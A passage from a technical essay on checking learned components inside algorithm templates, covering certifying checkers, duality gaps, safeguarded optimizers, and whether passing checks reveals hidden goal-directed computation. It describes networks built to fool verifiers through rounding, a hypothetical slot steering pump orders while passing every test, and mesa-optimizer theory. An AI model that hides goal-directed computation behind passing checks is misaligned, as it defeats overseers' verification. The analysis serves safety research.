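Finally, most verifiers ignore rounding, as the Bellman-Ford theorem did. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network could use this sum as a switch that a proof about real numbers would treat as always on. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to fool verifiers by detecting the order and precision of operations in this way, and the networks fooled every verifier tested. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such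 a switch, but a proof about real numbers doesn't rule one out.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends that verifiers model the rounding in the deployed network, or that designers use low-precision networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. The solver's own rounding also matters. In one case, Teuber and colleagues got very different maximums from a solver for the same problem, depending on which queries they had run before. They therefore discarded a branch of the search only after an exact solver, which works with fractions, confirmed that the branch was impossible.

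## Checking each answer while the network runs

Solvers can prove only fairly small networks equivalent to their templates, and only over a limited region of inputs. An option that takes less computation is to leave the network unverified and check each answer as the network produces it. The check has to work without knowing the right answer, and it should take much less computation than running the template algorithm to the end.

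*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes ordinary programs whose answers can be checked on each run. A *certifying algorithm* returns a witness with each output, and a simple separate program, the checker, uses the witness to confirm that the output is right. For example, a program that reports 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 can also return the numbers 3 and −2 as a witness. The checker confirms that 6 divides both inputs and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6.

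A bug in LEDA, a software library, encouraged the practice of checking each answer as a program runs. LEDA had declared that a certain graph couldn't be drawn without crossing edges, and in 1993 a researcher sent the developers such a drawing. The code had implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly. A structured network has a similar weakness, since a proof about its template algorithm doesn't cover the trained network. If a checker tests each answer, the user has to trust only the checker, which is often simple enough to prove correct by machine. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such a proof.

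### Certificates for shortest paths and the Lasso

If all edge lengths are positive, a list of distances $d_v$ is correct whenever it meets three conditions:

- The source has distance 0.
- No edge offers a shortcut, so $d_v \le d_u + w_{(u,v)}$ for every edge from $u$ to $v$.
- Every other node $v$ has an incoming edge with $d_v = d_u + w_{(u,v)}$.

The condition on shortcuts rules out distances that are too long, and the equality rules out distances that are too short. Together they are stricter than a fixed-point test. For example, if every node has distance 0, another round of Bellman-Ford changes nothing, because each node can keep its current distance. But the equality fails, because 0 plus a positive edge length can't equal 0.

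If edges can have length 0, the certificate can accept wrong distances. McConnell and colleagues give an example in which the source reaches node $u$ by an edge of length 1, and edges of length 0 run both ways between $u$ and $v$. Assigning distance 0 to the source, $u$ and $v$ meets all three conditions, because the distance to $u$ can be derived from the distance to $v$ and vice versa.

A trained network's distances are also rarely exact, so the equality would usually fail. The checker can avoid both problems by using the network's pointers. It follows them back to the source, rejects any loop, and adds up the true edge lengths. Each sum is the length of a real route, so it can't be less than the shortest distance, and the checker only has to test the condition on shortcuts. If no edge violates that condition by more than $\varepsilon$, each route is at most $k\varepsilon$ longer than the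 shortest one, where $k$ is the number of edges on the shortest route.

For the Lasso, an answer $z$ is optimal exactly when every pattern $j$ satisfies

$$D_j^\top(x - Dz) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) \;\text{ if } z_j \ne 0, \qquad |D_j^\top(x - Dz)| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } z_j = 0$$

Checking this costs about as much as one ISTA step. A network will almost never satisfy the equalities exactly, so a bound on the error is more useful. Take any vector $y$ with $|D_j^\top y| \le \lambda$ for every pattern. The *duality gap* is

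$$F_x(z) - \big(x^\top y - \tfrac{1}{2}\|y\|^2\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz - y\|^2 + \big(\lambda\|z\|_1 - y^\top Dz\big)$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative for every $z$, so $x^\top y - \tfrac12\|y\|^2$ is at most the minimum of the objective. The gap is therefore at least $F_x(z)$ minus that minimum. A natural choice for $y$ is the unexplained part of the signal, $x - Dz$, rescaled to stay within the limits.

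In the one-number problem with $x = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a layer with a threshold that was too low settled at 0.8 instead of 0.7, leaving 0.1 of the signal unexplained. Setting $y$ to 0.1 gives a gap of 0.08. Setting it to 0.2, the largest value allowed, gives a gap of 0.005, which is exactly the excess in the objective. The gap is never smaller than the excess for any permitted $y$, so a badly chosen $y$ can only make an answer look worse than it is.

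A small gap guarantees that the objective is nearly optimal and that the reconstruction $Dz$ is within $\sqrt{2 \times \text{gap}}$ of the best one. The weights $z$ may still be far from a Lasso solution if the dictionary has more patterns than pixels. The gap is also the wrong certificate for a network trained to recover the true signal.

### Networks that produce their own witnesses

When no simple formula supplies a good $y$, a second network can predict one. *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024) proposed training such networks for a broad class of convex problems. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck use the idea to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. This is a linear program, which minimizes a cost $c^\top p$ subject to $Ap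 \ge b$. One network proposes $p$, and another proposes a witness $y \ge 0$ with $A^\top y = c$. Then

$$b^\top y \;\le\; (Ap)^\top y \;=\; c^\top p$$

so $b^\top y$ is a lower bound on the cost of every valid plan. If the two networks' values differ by more than a chosen tolerance, a classical solver takes over. Fixed repair steps after each network make its output satisfy the constraints, since the bound would otherwise prove nothing.

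Klamkin and colleagues tested the combination on 240,000 demand patterns per grid. They compared training on the whole duality gap with training only on the part above 1%. The table gives the speed-up over the classical solver alone, for grids with 1,354 and 9,241 connection points.

| Grid | Training reduces | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 points | Whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
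| 1,354 points | Gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 9,241 points | Whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 points | Gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

A speed-up of 1.9 means the classical solver still did about half of its original work. These networks had learned to get just below 1%, so many of their answers failed the check at 0.5%. At 1% on the larger grid, the total time was about 0.77 seconds instead of 711 seconds, and most of it was spent running the networks.

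### Safeguarding each step

Checking only the final answer can waste a whole run. *Safeguarding* checks every step and replaces the bad ones. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, combine a learned step $T_\theta$ with a classical step $T$, such as ISTA's. From the current state $z_k$, each round works as follows:

1. Compute the learned proposal $\hat z = T_\theta(z_k)$.
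2. Measure its residual under the classical step, $\|\hat z - T(\hat z)\|$.
3. If the residual is at most $\alpha\mu_k$, accept the proposal. Otherwise, use $T(z_k)$.
4. If the new state's residual is at most $\alpha\mu_k$, update the reference value $\mu_k$ using that residual. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The constant $\alpha$ is below 1 (0.99 in the experiments), and $\mu_1$ is the initial residual. The simplest update sets $\mu$ to the latest residual that passed. Another uses a moving average, which lets the residual rise now and then.

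The safeguard changes the result for the layer that otherwise settles at 0.8. The starting point is 0, where ISTA with step size ½ has a residual of 0.35. From there, the layer produces 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, with residuals of 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and the safeguard accepts all three. The layer then produces 0.75, whose residual is 0.025, so the safeguard rejects it and takes an ISTA step, which stays at 0.7.

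Heaton and colleagues prove that the distance to the set of solutions goes to zero under three conditions on the classical step. Its fixed points must be exactly the solutions, it must be an average of the identity map and a map that never increases the distance between two states, and its residual must stay above some positive number for states far from the origin. If the safeguard accepts infinitely many learned steps, $\mu$ goes to zero, and so does the residual, because classical steps never increase it. If the safeguard accepts only finitely many, the run eventually becomes the classical algorithm, which converges.

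The proof places no condition on the learned step, so the safeguard would make even a network with random parameters converge, by rejecting its bad proposals.

The next table shows how often the classical step took over when the test data differed from the training data.

| Learned method | Change in the data | Use of the classical step |
|---|---|---|
| ALISTA on the Lasso | Twice as many nonzero weights, and larger ones | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
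| LISTA variant for cleaning up images | Black and white specks instead of Gaussian noise | Intermittently after step 2 |
| D-LADMM, another sparse-coding network | Denser and larger signals and noise | About half the runs at step 3, none at step 7 |
| Learned gradient steps for nonnegative least squares | Larger signals | Never |

Without the safeguard, the first three methods diverged on these data. For ALISTA, replacing a few steps was enough to restore convergence.

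A safeguard can also slow down a network that is working well. In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya and colleagues compared versions of a Lasso solver with learned step sizes, with and without a safeguard. To get within 0.0001 of the lowest objective, the solver needed an average of 36 steps without the safeguard and 50 with it, while untrained FISTA needed 60. To get within 0.01, the safeguard made almost no difference (26 steps without it, 25 with). But on signals with larger weights, the solver without the safeguard ended with an error at least 100 million times its starting error.

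Safeguarding hurts performance partly because it rejects steps that would have helped later, like the large steps in the Chebyshev sequence. Sambharya and colleagues also point out that eventual convergence does not bound the error after a fixed number of steps. A safeguarded ten-layer network therefore still needs a check on its final answer, such as the duality gap.

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) compares losses instead of using the residual test. It runs the learned and classical optimizers side by side for several steps, then uses their losses to choose which one to continue from, so it needs the computation for both.

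### Guarantees without a fallback

Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, try to make rejection unnecessary. They start from a classical algorithm that multiplies the distance to the solutions by at most $\gamma < 1$ at every step. They add a learned correction $v_t$ to each step and force its size to decay like $\gamma^t$, up to a polynomial factor. The resulting algorithm converges at the same rate, again up to a polynomial factor. They also prove that essentially every algorithm with that rate has this form, so the restriction excludes only algorithms that converge more slowly or not at all.

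The polynomial factor can matter in a short run. If $\gamma = ½$ and each correction can be as large as $(½)^t$, the error after $t$ steps is at most $(½)^t(e_0 + 2t)$, where $e_0$ is the starting error. With $e_0 = 0.7$ and ten steps, the bound is 0.020, compared with 0.0007 for the classical algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover ISTA when the dictionary has more patterns than pixels, because ISTA then has no fixed rate that holds from every starting point.

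Other guarantees are weaker or don't cover the optimizer that users run. Hadou and Ribeiro, who impose progress constraints during training, prove that constraint violations shrink only until they reach a certain level. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* notes that one statistical guarantee covers an optimizer that draws new random settings for every problem, whereas users run one with fixed settings.

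### Correcting a learned sampler

A sampler's output needs a different kind of check, because no single sample is right or wrong. The Metropolis-Hastings method corrects the sampler's long-run behavior instead. Suppose the target probability of an object $x$ is proportional to a known reward $R(x)$, and a network proposes moving from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $q(x' \mid x)$. The method accepts the move with probability

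$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{R(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{R(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

and otherwise records $x$ again. Multiplying this by $R(x)\,q(x' \mid x)$ gives the smaller of $R(x)\,q(x' \mid x)$ and $R(x')\,q(x \mid x')$, which stays the same when $x$ and $x'$ swap places. In the target distribution, moves in the two directions therefore balance exactly, so the distribution doesn't change. This holds for any proposal network whose parameters stay fixed during the run.

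In the earlier example, two objects have rewards 1 and 3, and a faulty GFlowNet picks each half the time. The method accepts every move to the higher-reward object but only a third of the moves away from it. In the long run, it visits the two objects with the correct probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4.

The correction requires the exact probability of each proposal in both directions, which is hard to compute when a network can build the same object by many routes. The proposals must also reach every object often enough. If the network proposes $B$ only once in a million tries, as in the earlier example with equal rewards for $A$ and $B$, the corrected sampler stays at $A$ for about a million steps and then at $B$ for about as long. During the first thousand steps, it will almost certainly produce only $A$ and accept every proposal. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that the samples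 follow the target distribution.

### Where checks on answers run out

Many problems have no known witness that can be checked quickly. McConnell and colleagues explain why such witnesses are hard to find for fast randomized algorithms that sometimes err. Suppose such an algorithm is right at least three-quarters of the time, and an equally fast deterministic checker could use a witness to recognize its correct answers. Rerunning the algorithm until an answer passed would take at most 4/3 runs on average and would never give a wrong result. The witness would therefore make it possible to build an error-free algorithm of about the same speed, and for many problems no such algorithm is known. Sometimes a checker that may err with small probability is available instead.

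Answers from belief propagation on graphs with loops are also hard to check. A tester can confirm with little computation that the messages have stopped changing, but the resulting beliefs may still be far from the true marginals. Computing exact marginals is in general as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and short proofs of such counts are unlikely to exist.

Even when certificates exist, the chosen type may be unable to represent the best solution. *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) separates the resulting error, which training can't remove, from the error that training can reduce. In its example, a certificate designed for cliques (groups of nodes that are all connected to one another) can't describe a path.

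Frequent fallback removes the reason for using a network. Each safeguarded step requires a learned proposal and a classical step to test it, so a network whose proposals always fail needs more computation than ISTA to produce the same result. A sudden rise in the fallback rate suggests that the inputs no longer resemble the training data, so the rate is still worth recording. A low rate shows that the proposals pass the test, but not that the network follows its template, because a lookup table of stored solutions would also pass.

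Different answers can pass the same check. If a dictionary contains the same pattern twice and the Lasso gives it a total weight of 0.7, the splits (0.7, 0), (0.35, 0.35) and (0, 0.7) all have the same objective, so the best available $y$ gives each a duality gap of zero. In the power-grid example, a 1% tolerance may allow many plans that use different power stations, and the learned part determines which one the operator receives.

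## Why a faithful template does not settle what its learned parts compute

The learned part of the power-grid system may choose among acceptable plans because of some bias left over from training. Or it may perform *goal-directed computation*, selecting outputs by their expected effect on some outcome, such as the income of one power station. Either way, its plans can pass the 1% check. The strength of a pass as evidence about a slot's contents depends on how likely different contents are to pass.

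### When a pass is no evidence

An observation helps decide between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the law of likelihood. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) explains that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, and that statisticians who use it treat a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and one above 32 as strong evidence.

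Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a slot's contents are goal-directed, and $B$ the hypothesis that they perform some other, harmless computation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(B \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

If a check passes whatever the slot contains, both probabilities of a pass are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. A tester who gave $G$ a 1% chance before the check should still give it 1% afterwards. Repeating the check on a thousand inputs doesn't help, because the product of the ratios is still 1.

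A guarantee that holds for any parameters can't show what the learned part computes, because it would still hold if the parameters were different. A softmax output sums to one with any network behind it. Heaton and colleagues' safeguard ensures convergence with any learned step, and Metropolis-Hastings keeps the right distribution with any fixed proposal network. Kuck and colleagues say their strictest layer keeps many properties of belief propagation "for any choice of the parameters", provided the learned part meets their conditions. Such guarantees are valuable because people can rely on them without inspecting the learned part.

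"Goal-directed contents" covers many parameter settings, and *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) repeats the statistician Richard Royall's point that the law of likelihood does not apply to hypotheses that combine several possibilities. This doesn't matter when every setting would pass the check, because the probability of passing is then 1 however the settings are weighted. But when some contents would fail, the tester has to guess how often goal-directed and harmless contents pass. Suppose 90% of goal-directed contents and 99% of harmless ones would pass. A pass then lowers a 1% suspicion of goal-directed contents only to 0.91%, while a failure raises it to about 9%.

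This argument doesn't apply to checks that determine what the slot computes. Nerem and colleagues' theorem leaves no spare parameters for a second computation, and anyone who runs one of the programs extracted by Papazov and colleagues can read every transition in it.

### Two opposite answers that both pass

A small Ising model shows how much a slot can decide without failing a check. Take four binary variables and link every pair with the same factor, which favours equal values:

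$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 2 \\ 2 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

No factor favours 0 or 1 for any single variable, which physicists call having no external field. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the distribution unchanged, so each variable's exact marginal is (1/2, 1/2).

Suppose every factor sends the message $(1, s)$. Each variable has three factors, so it multiplies two incoming messages and passes $(1, s^2)$ to the third. The factor then sends $(7 + 2s^2,\; 2 + 7s^2)$. The messages stop changing when

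$$s = \frac{2 + 7s^2}{7 + 2s^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (s-1)(s-2)(2s-1) = 0$$

This equation has three solutions: $s = 1$, where all beliefs are (1/2, 1/2); $s = 2$, where the belief that a variable equals 1 is 8/9; and $s = ½$, where that belief is 1/9. *Ferromagnetic Ising Model on multiregular random graphs* (2024) proves the same pattern for a general recursion on trees without an external field, which has only the neutral fixed point when coupling is weak and exactly three fixed points when it is strong. In the four-variable model, coupling is strong when the larger entry in the table is more than three times the smaller one.

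Belief propagation needs starting messages, which are usually constants or random values. Suppose a learned slot sets them instead and the rest of the template is unchanged. If the slot sets $s = 1.1$, the next values are about 1.111 and 1.124, and $s$ climbs to 2. If it sets $s = 0.9$, the next value is about 0.890, and $s$ falls to ½. The slot therefore determines whether the network reports 1 or 0, even though every later step is an exact step of belief propagation.

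The usual checks can't detect this influence:

- The beliefs sum to one.
- The final state is a fixed point of belief propagation, and its residual is zero.
- The factor beliefs agree with the variable beliefs. At $s = 2$, the pairwise table is (7, 8, 8, 112) divided by 135, and its row sums are 1/9 and 8/9.
- Both answers give the same estimate of $Z$, 140,625, so that estimate can't separate them either.

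Comparing the beliefs with the exact marginals would reject both answers, but it would also reject ordinary belief propagation. The neutral fixed point has the right marginals, yet its estimate of $Z$ is worse, at 132,860 compared with the true value of 261,954. *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima* (2019) notes that without an external field, the optimal fixed point often doesn't correspond to the true marginals. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (Knoll, 2022) found that accuracy varies widely among a model's fixed points.

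Suppose the variables record whether four linked pumps have failed, and a report of failure triggers an order for replacements. One slot might always start at 1.1 because training happened to leave it there. Another might predict which report would lead to the larger order and set its starting value to produce that report. When the predicted report is a failure, the two slots produce identical messages, so nothing the tests record can distinguish them.

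A tester could swap the labels 0 and 1 and check whether the answer swaps too. If it doesn't, the slot is breaking the tie, but the test doesn't show on what basis. Changing the price of pumps while keeping the factor tables the same would be more informative. That test works only if the tester has already thought that the slot might respond to the price. A slot that receives only the tables has little to base such a prediction on, which is one reason restricting slots can help.

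### Look-ahead inside a chess program

The pump example is artificial, but researchers have also examined the learned parts of a real program, the open chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations and visits a move more often if a policy network rates it highly or if a value network predicts a good result from the positions that follow. The engine then plays the most-visited move. MCTS is the template, and the two networks fill its slots. The search is ordinary code, so it can run exactly as designed with any networks in those slots.

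In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the surrounding search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 online puzzles with a single winning move, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They ran three main tests of whether the network's choice of move one depends on information about move three, where move one is the player's move, move two is the opponent's reply and move three is the player's next move.

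- *Replacing a square's vector.* They altered one detail of the position, such as a single piece, and copied the resulting vector for one square into the run on the original position. At the square where move three would land, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the target of move one, the most influential other square averaged only 0.55.
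- *Cutting one connection.* An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the target of move three back to the target of move one. Setting that one attention value to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero had a much smaller effect.
- *Reading out the future move.* A simple trained probe predicted the target of move three with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, it managed 15%.

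Together, these tests are strong evidence of look-ahead on the selected puzzles. The probe alone would show only that the information is present, but the other two tests show that the network uses it. The selection limits how far the result extends, though. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

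In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested later moves and found effects up to move seven, though they were weak by then. He also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the square where one line would continue at move three often made the network favour the other line. We would expect this if the network weighs alternatives, but Cruz concedes that he can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

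In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed a newer Leela network into many simple features. They found the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, and the two sets overlapped by 7% on average. The network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel, though separate features don't show that it compares the predicted outcomes. In one position, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects the player's own pawn on a distant square, the probability rose to 90.6%.

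### When the network finds the answer and discards it

Look-ahead in a network doesn't necessarily determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and applied its output stage to the intermediate layers to see which move each would give. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

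Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Cutting the same attention value reduced the log odds of the correct move here too, and probes could read out move three with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had solved before, so favouring safe play is useful in some positions.

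The training target did not cause these errors. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes how Leela's developers train a newer network of this kind. The policy output imitates how often a tree search visited each move, and the value output predicts the result of the game. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the discarded puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. These positions had probably never appeared in training, and the network applied a usually helpful preference in cases where it was wrong.

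Checking the search code would not have produced any of these findings. Even a machine-checked proof that Leela implements MCTS would hold whether its policy network looks ahead, doesn't look ahead, or looks ahead and then ignores the result.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game and no search program around it. The network isn't a learned component of a planner, but it shows that training can produce planning where the designer supplied none.

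Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Over the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, resembling bidirectional search. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

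To test whether the plans affect actions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one, then altered the agent's internal plan to favour the longer route. When they changed the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the agent drops a blocked or worse route for a better one.

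Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paced in circles at the start of a level, a behavior that gave it more time to compute and that training had rewarded. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gets closer to a mechanism by identifying parts of the network that directly represent the tendency to move in each direction and examining how the network's filters extend a plan from square to square.

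### The theory of learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a trained network that meets the definition a *mesa-optimizer*. Leela's tree search is an optimizer by design under this definition, but whether its policy slot contains another is an open question.

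They expect varied tasks to favour learned optimization, and illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total amount of optimization $P$ to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different strategy. Building a network that can do an amount $x$ of its own optimization costs $f(x)$. Training spends the rest on ready-made strategies, so each situation benefits from a total of

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

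Suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The best $x$ is 1 with 2 situations and 5 with 10. Ready-made strategies become less worthwhile as the number of situations grows, because training must divide its effort among all the situations, while the network can concentrate on the one it faces. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with questionable assumptions.

They also suggest that a built-in search might reduce the benefit of learning another one. Leela's network learned to look ahead despite the search around it, probably because it was trained to predict the result of a search in a single pass, and it can do that better by working out some of the continuation itself. So a built-in search doesn't guarantee that the learned parts stay simple. The suggestion could still be right, since look-ahead isn't necessarily optimization and might have been stronger without the built-in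 search.

If a network learns to optimize, training may not determine its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A network that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp behave identically there, so a loss that depends only on behavior is the same for both. This is the equal-likelihood argument applied to goals instead of slots. The two networks would behave differently if someone disconnected the lamp.

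The theory's weakest point is its definition of an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues partly recognize. They write that no general and precise definition exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is an optimizer. They also assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but admit that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A network might steer towards the same outcome using rules of thumb, without any search, or it might search for the best next move and have no objective beyond that move. Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do arithmetic with heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

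### Look-ahead, optimization and goals

A network *looks ahead* if it uses information about future steps to choose its present output. It *optimizes* if it also compares options by an internal measure of how good they are. It has a *goal of its own* if it keeps selecting for some outcome even when that outcome differs from what the trained task requires. A network that follows a single line of play to its end looks ahead without optimizing, and one that chooses the best of several lines may still only be doing the task it was trained to do.

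| Study | Look-ahead | Optimization | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Strong evidence on selected puzzles | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz, chess | Evidence up to move seven | Suggestive: two lines affect each other | Not tested |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Present even when the output is wrong | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, chess | Found in an example | Parallel processing, but no comparison shown | Not tested |
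| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Strong evidence | Suggestive: the agent revises poor plans | Not tested |

Sandmann and colleagues showed that the chess network's late layers favour safe moves, even in some positions where safe play conflicts with winning. This does not establish that safe play is a goal of the network, because a fixed bias against sacrifices would produce the same pattern without any prediction of what safe play would achieve.

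### Replies to the equal-likelihood argument

By the equal-likelihood argument, an uninformative check leaves the tester's earlier opinion unchanged, and that opinion may be well founded. The argument gives no reason to think that a slot has goals. A single trained step size can't predict anything. A larger slot could, but training may not reward it for doing so. In the Ising example, both extreme fixed points give the same estimate of $Z$, so a loss on that estimate would neither reward nor penalize a slot for predicting pump orders. Leela's training rewards look-ahead, but only as a way to match searches and game results, and no term in it rewards an outcome outside chess.

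This seems to me the best reply for most slots in use today, but it depends on the slot's size, inputs and training. A tester who relies on it should therefore report all three, and should not present the proof about the template as if it supported the same conclusion.

Explaining how a learned part works can provide evidence that checks on the template can't, because goal-directed and harmless parts should differ internally. Suppose an inspection would find planning machinery in 80% of goal-directed parts and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless ones. Finding nothing would then lower a 1% probability that a part is goal-directed to about 0.2%. The ten-connection shortest-path circuit from He and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because a reader can see the whole computation and it has no room for predictions about anything else.

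The discarded chess solutions show how a partial account can mislead. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to play the winning move, because they would have missed the separate late preference that overrode it. An account of a slot's mechanisms supports a conclusion about the whole slot only to the extent that it covers everything the slot does. A finite set of tests also cannot rule out behavior that appears only on untested inputs.

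The template also limits what a slot can do, whatever the slot contains. The slot in the Ising example can choose among the fixed points, but it can't make belief propagation converge to a belief of 0.6 for every variable. Similarly, Leela's search can override its policy network. With enough search, the engine recovered the solutions that the network had discarded. This protection depends on how much the template does after the slot runs. When Leela searches only a single position, it plays the move its policy network ranks highest.

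## How far small or restricted learned parts narrow the gap

A tester can sometimes rule out goal-directed computation in a slot before running any check, because the slot is too small for it or never receives the information it would require. To select an output by its expected effect, a slot must receive some information about the present situation, compare what different outputs would lead to, and vary its output accordingly. If the design makes any of this impossible, the tester doesn't need the template check for evidence about goals, only to establish that the rest of the network runs as designed.

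Training can still leave a bias in such a slot, because a fixed number can have the wrong value even though it can't implement goal-directed behavior.

### From twenty step sizes to a hundred million parameters

The table counts what training determines in two versions of a sparse-coding network with $n = 10$ pixels, $m = 20$ patterns and $T = 20$ layers. It compares the two versions with a discrete graph network and a general neural network.

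| Contents of the slots | Trained quantities | What inspection can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One step size per layer | $T = 20$ | Everything the slots compute |
| LISTA with tied matrices | $(nm + 2)T = 4{,}040$ | Each layer separately, but their joint effect only with more work |
| Transition table with two node states and two edge states | At most 22 entries | Every transition, once the rule for choosing a neighbour is also known |
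| General network, such as Leela's policy network | 109 million | Some mechanisms, on some inputs |

The 20 step sizes are the same for every signal, so they can't vary with the situation or be used to predict it. They also apply equally to all patterns.

LISTA's matrices can treat one pattern differently from the others. If a layer starts as an exact ISTA step and training doubles column 7 of $W$, the layer's fixed points become those of a Lasso with half the usual penalty on pattern 7. Comparing $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W$ with $D$ column by column would show this. If both of LISTA's matrices are free, the number of learned parameters rises to $(nm + m^2 + 1)T = 12{,}020$, and the layers can also combine their inputs in ways that inspecting any single layer would not reveal.

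Each of the 22 table entries is one of two states, so there are at most $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, possible tables. A tester can write out the trained table and prove what it does. But a short table doesn't guarantee a simple computation. The 15-state universal controller that Papazov and colleagues used as a reference would run a planning program if someone wrote one on its grid. A slot's small size therefore limits its computation only if the design also limits what the slot reads and where it can write.

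### What a slot can read, send and remember

In the pump example, a slot that receives only the factor tables can't respond to the price of pumps. It could still have learned a fixed preference, for instance if reports of failure always led to larger orders during training.

Limiting how many bits a slot sends makes its control less fine, but even one bit can have a large effect. In the four-variable Ising model, starting from a value above 1 instead of below 1 reversed every belief. A slot that sends one bit at each of 20 steps can produce about a million different sequences, and their possible effects depend on the template.

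A slot without memory of its own may still be able to store information in the template's state. Suppose the tester allows an error of 0.01 in each state. The slot could output 0.701 instead of 0.700 to mean "yes", then read the third decimal at the next step. Rounding the state to two decimals between steps would erase this information. The discrete network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restricts the state further than rounding does, because its vectors keep only the winning state. An edge length reaches the attention mechanism only as a mark showing whether it is the best among the competing edges.

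Each step's output in a template becomes the next step's input, so designers can't remove all feedback. They can more easily cut a longer loop that runs through the outside world. For example, if today's power plans influence tomorrow's demand, and engineers train the next network on the results, training may reward effects that nobody intended.

### Labels that carry extra information

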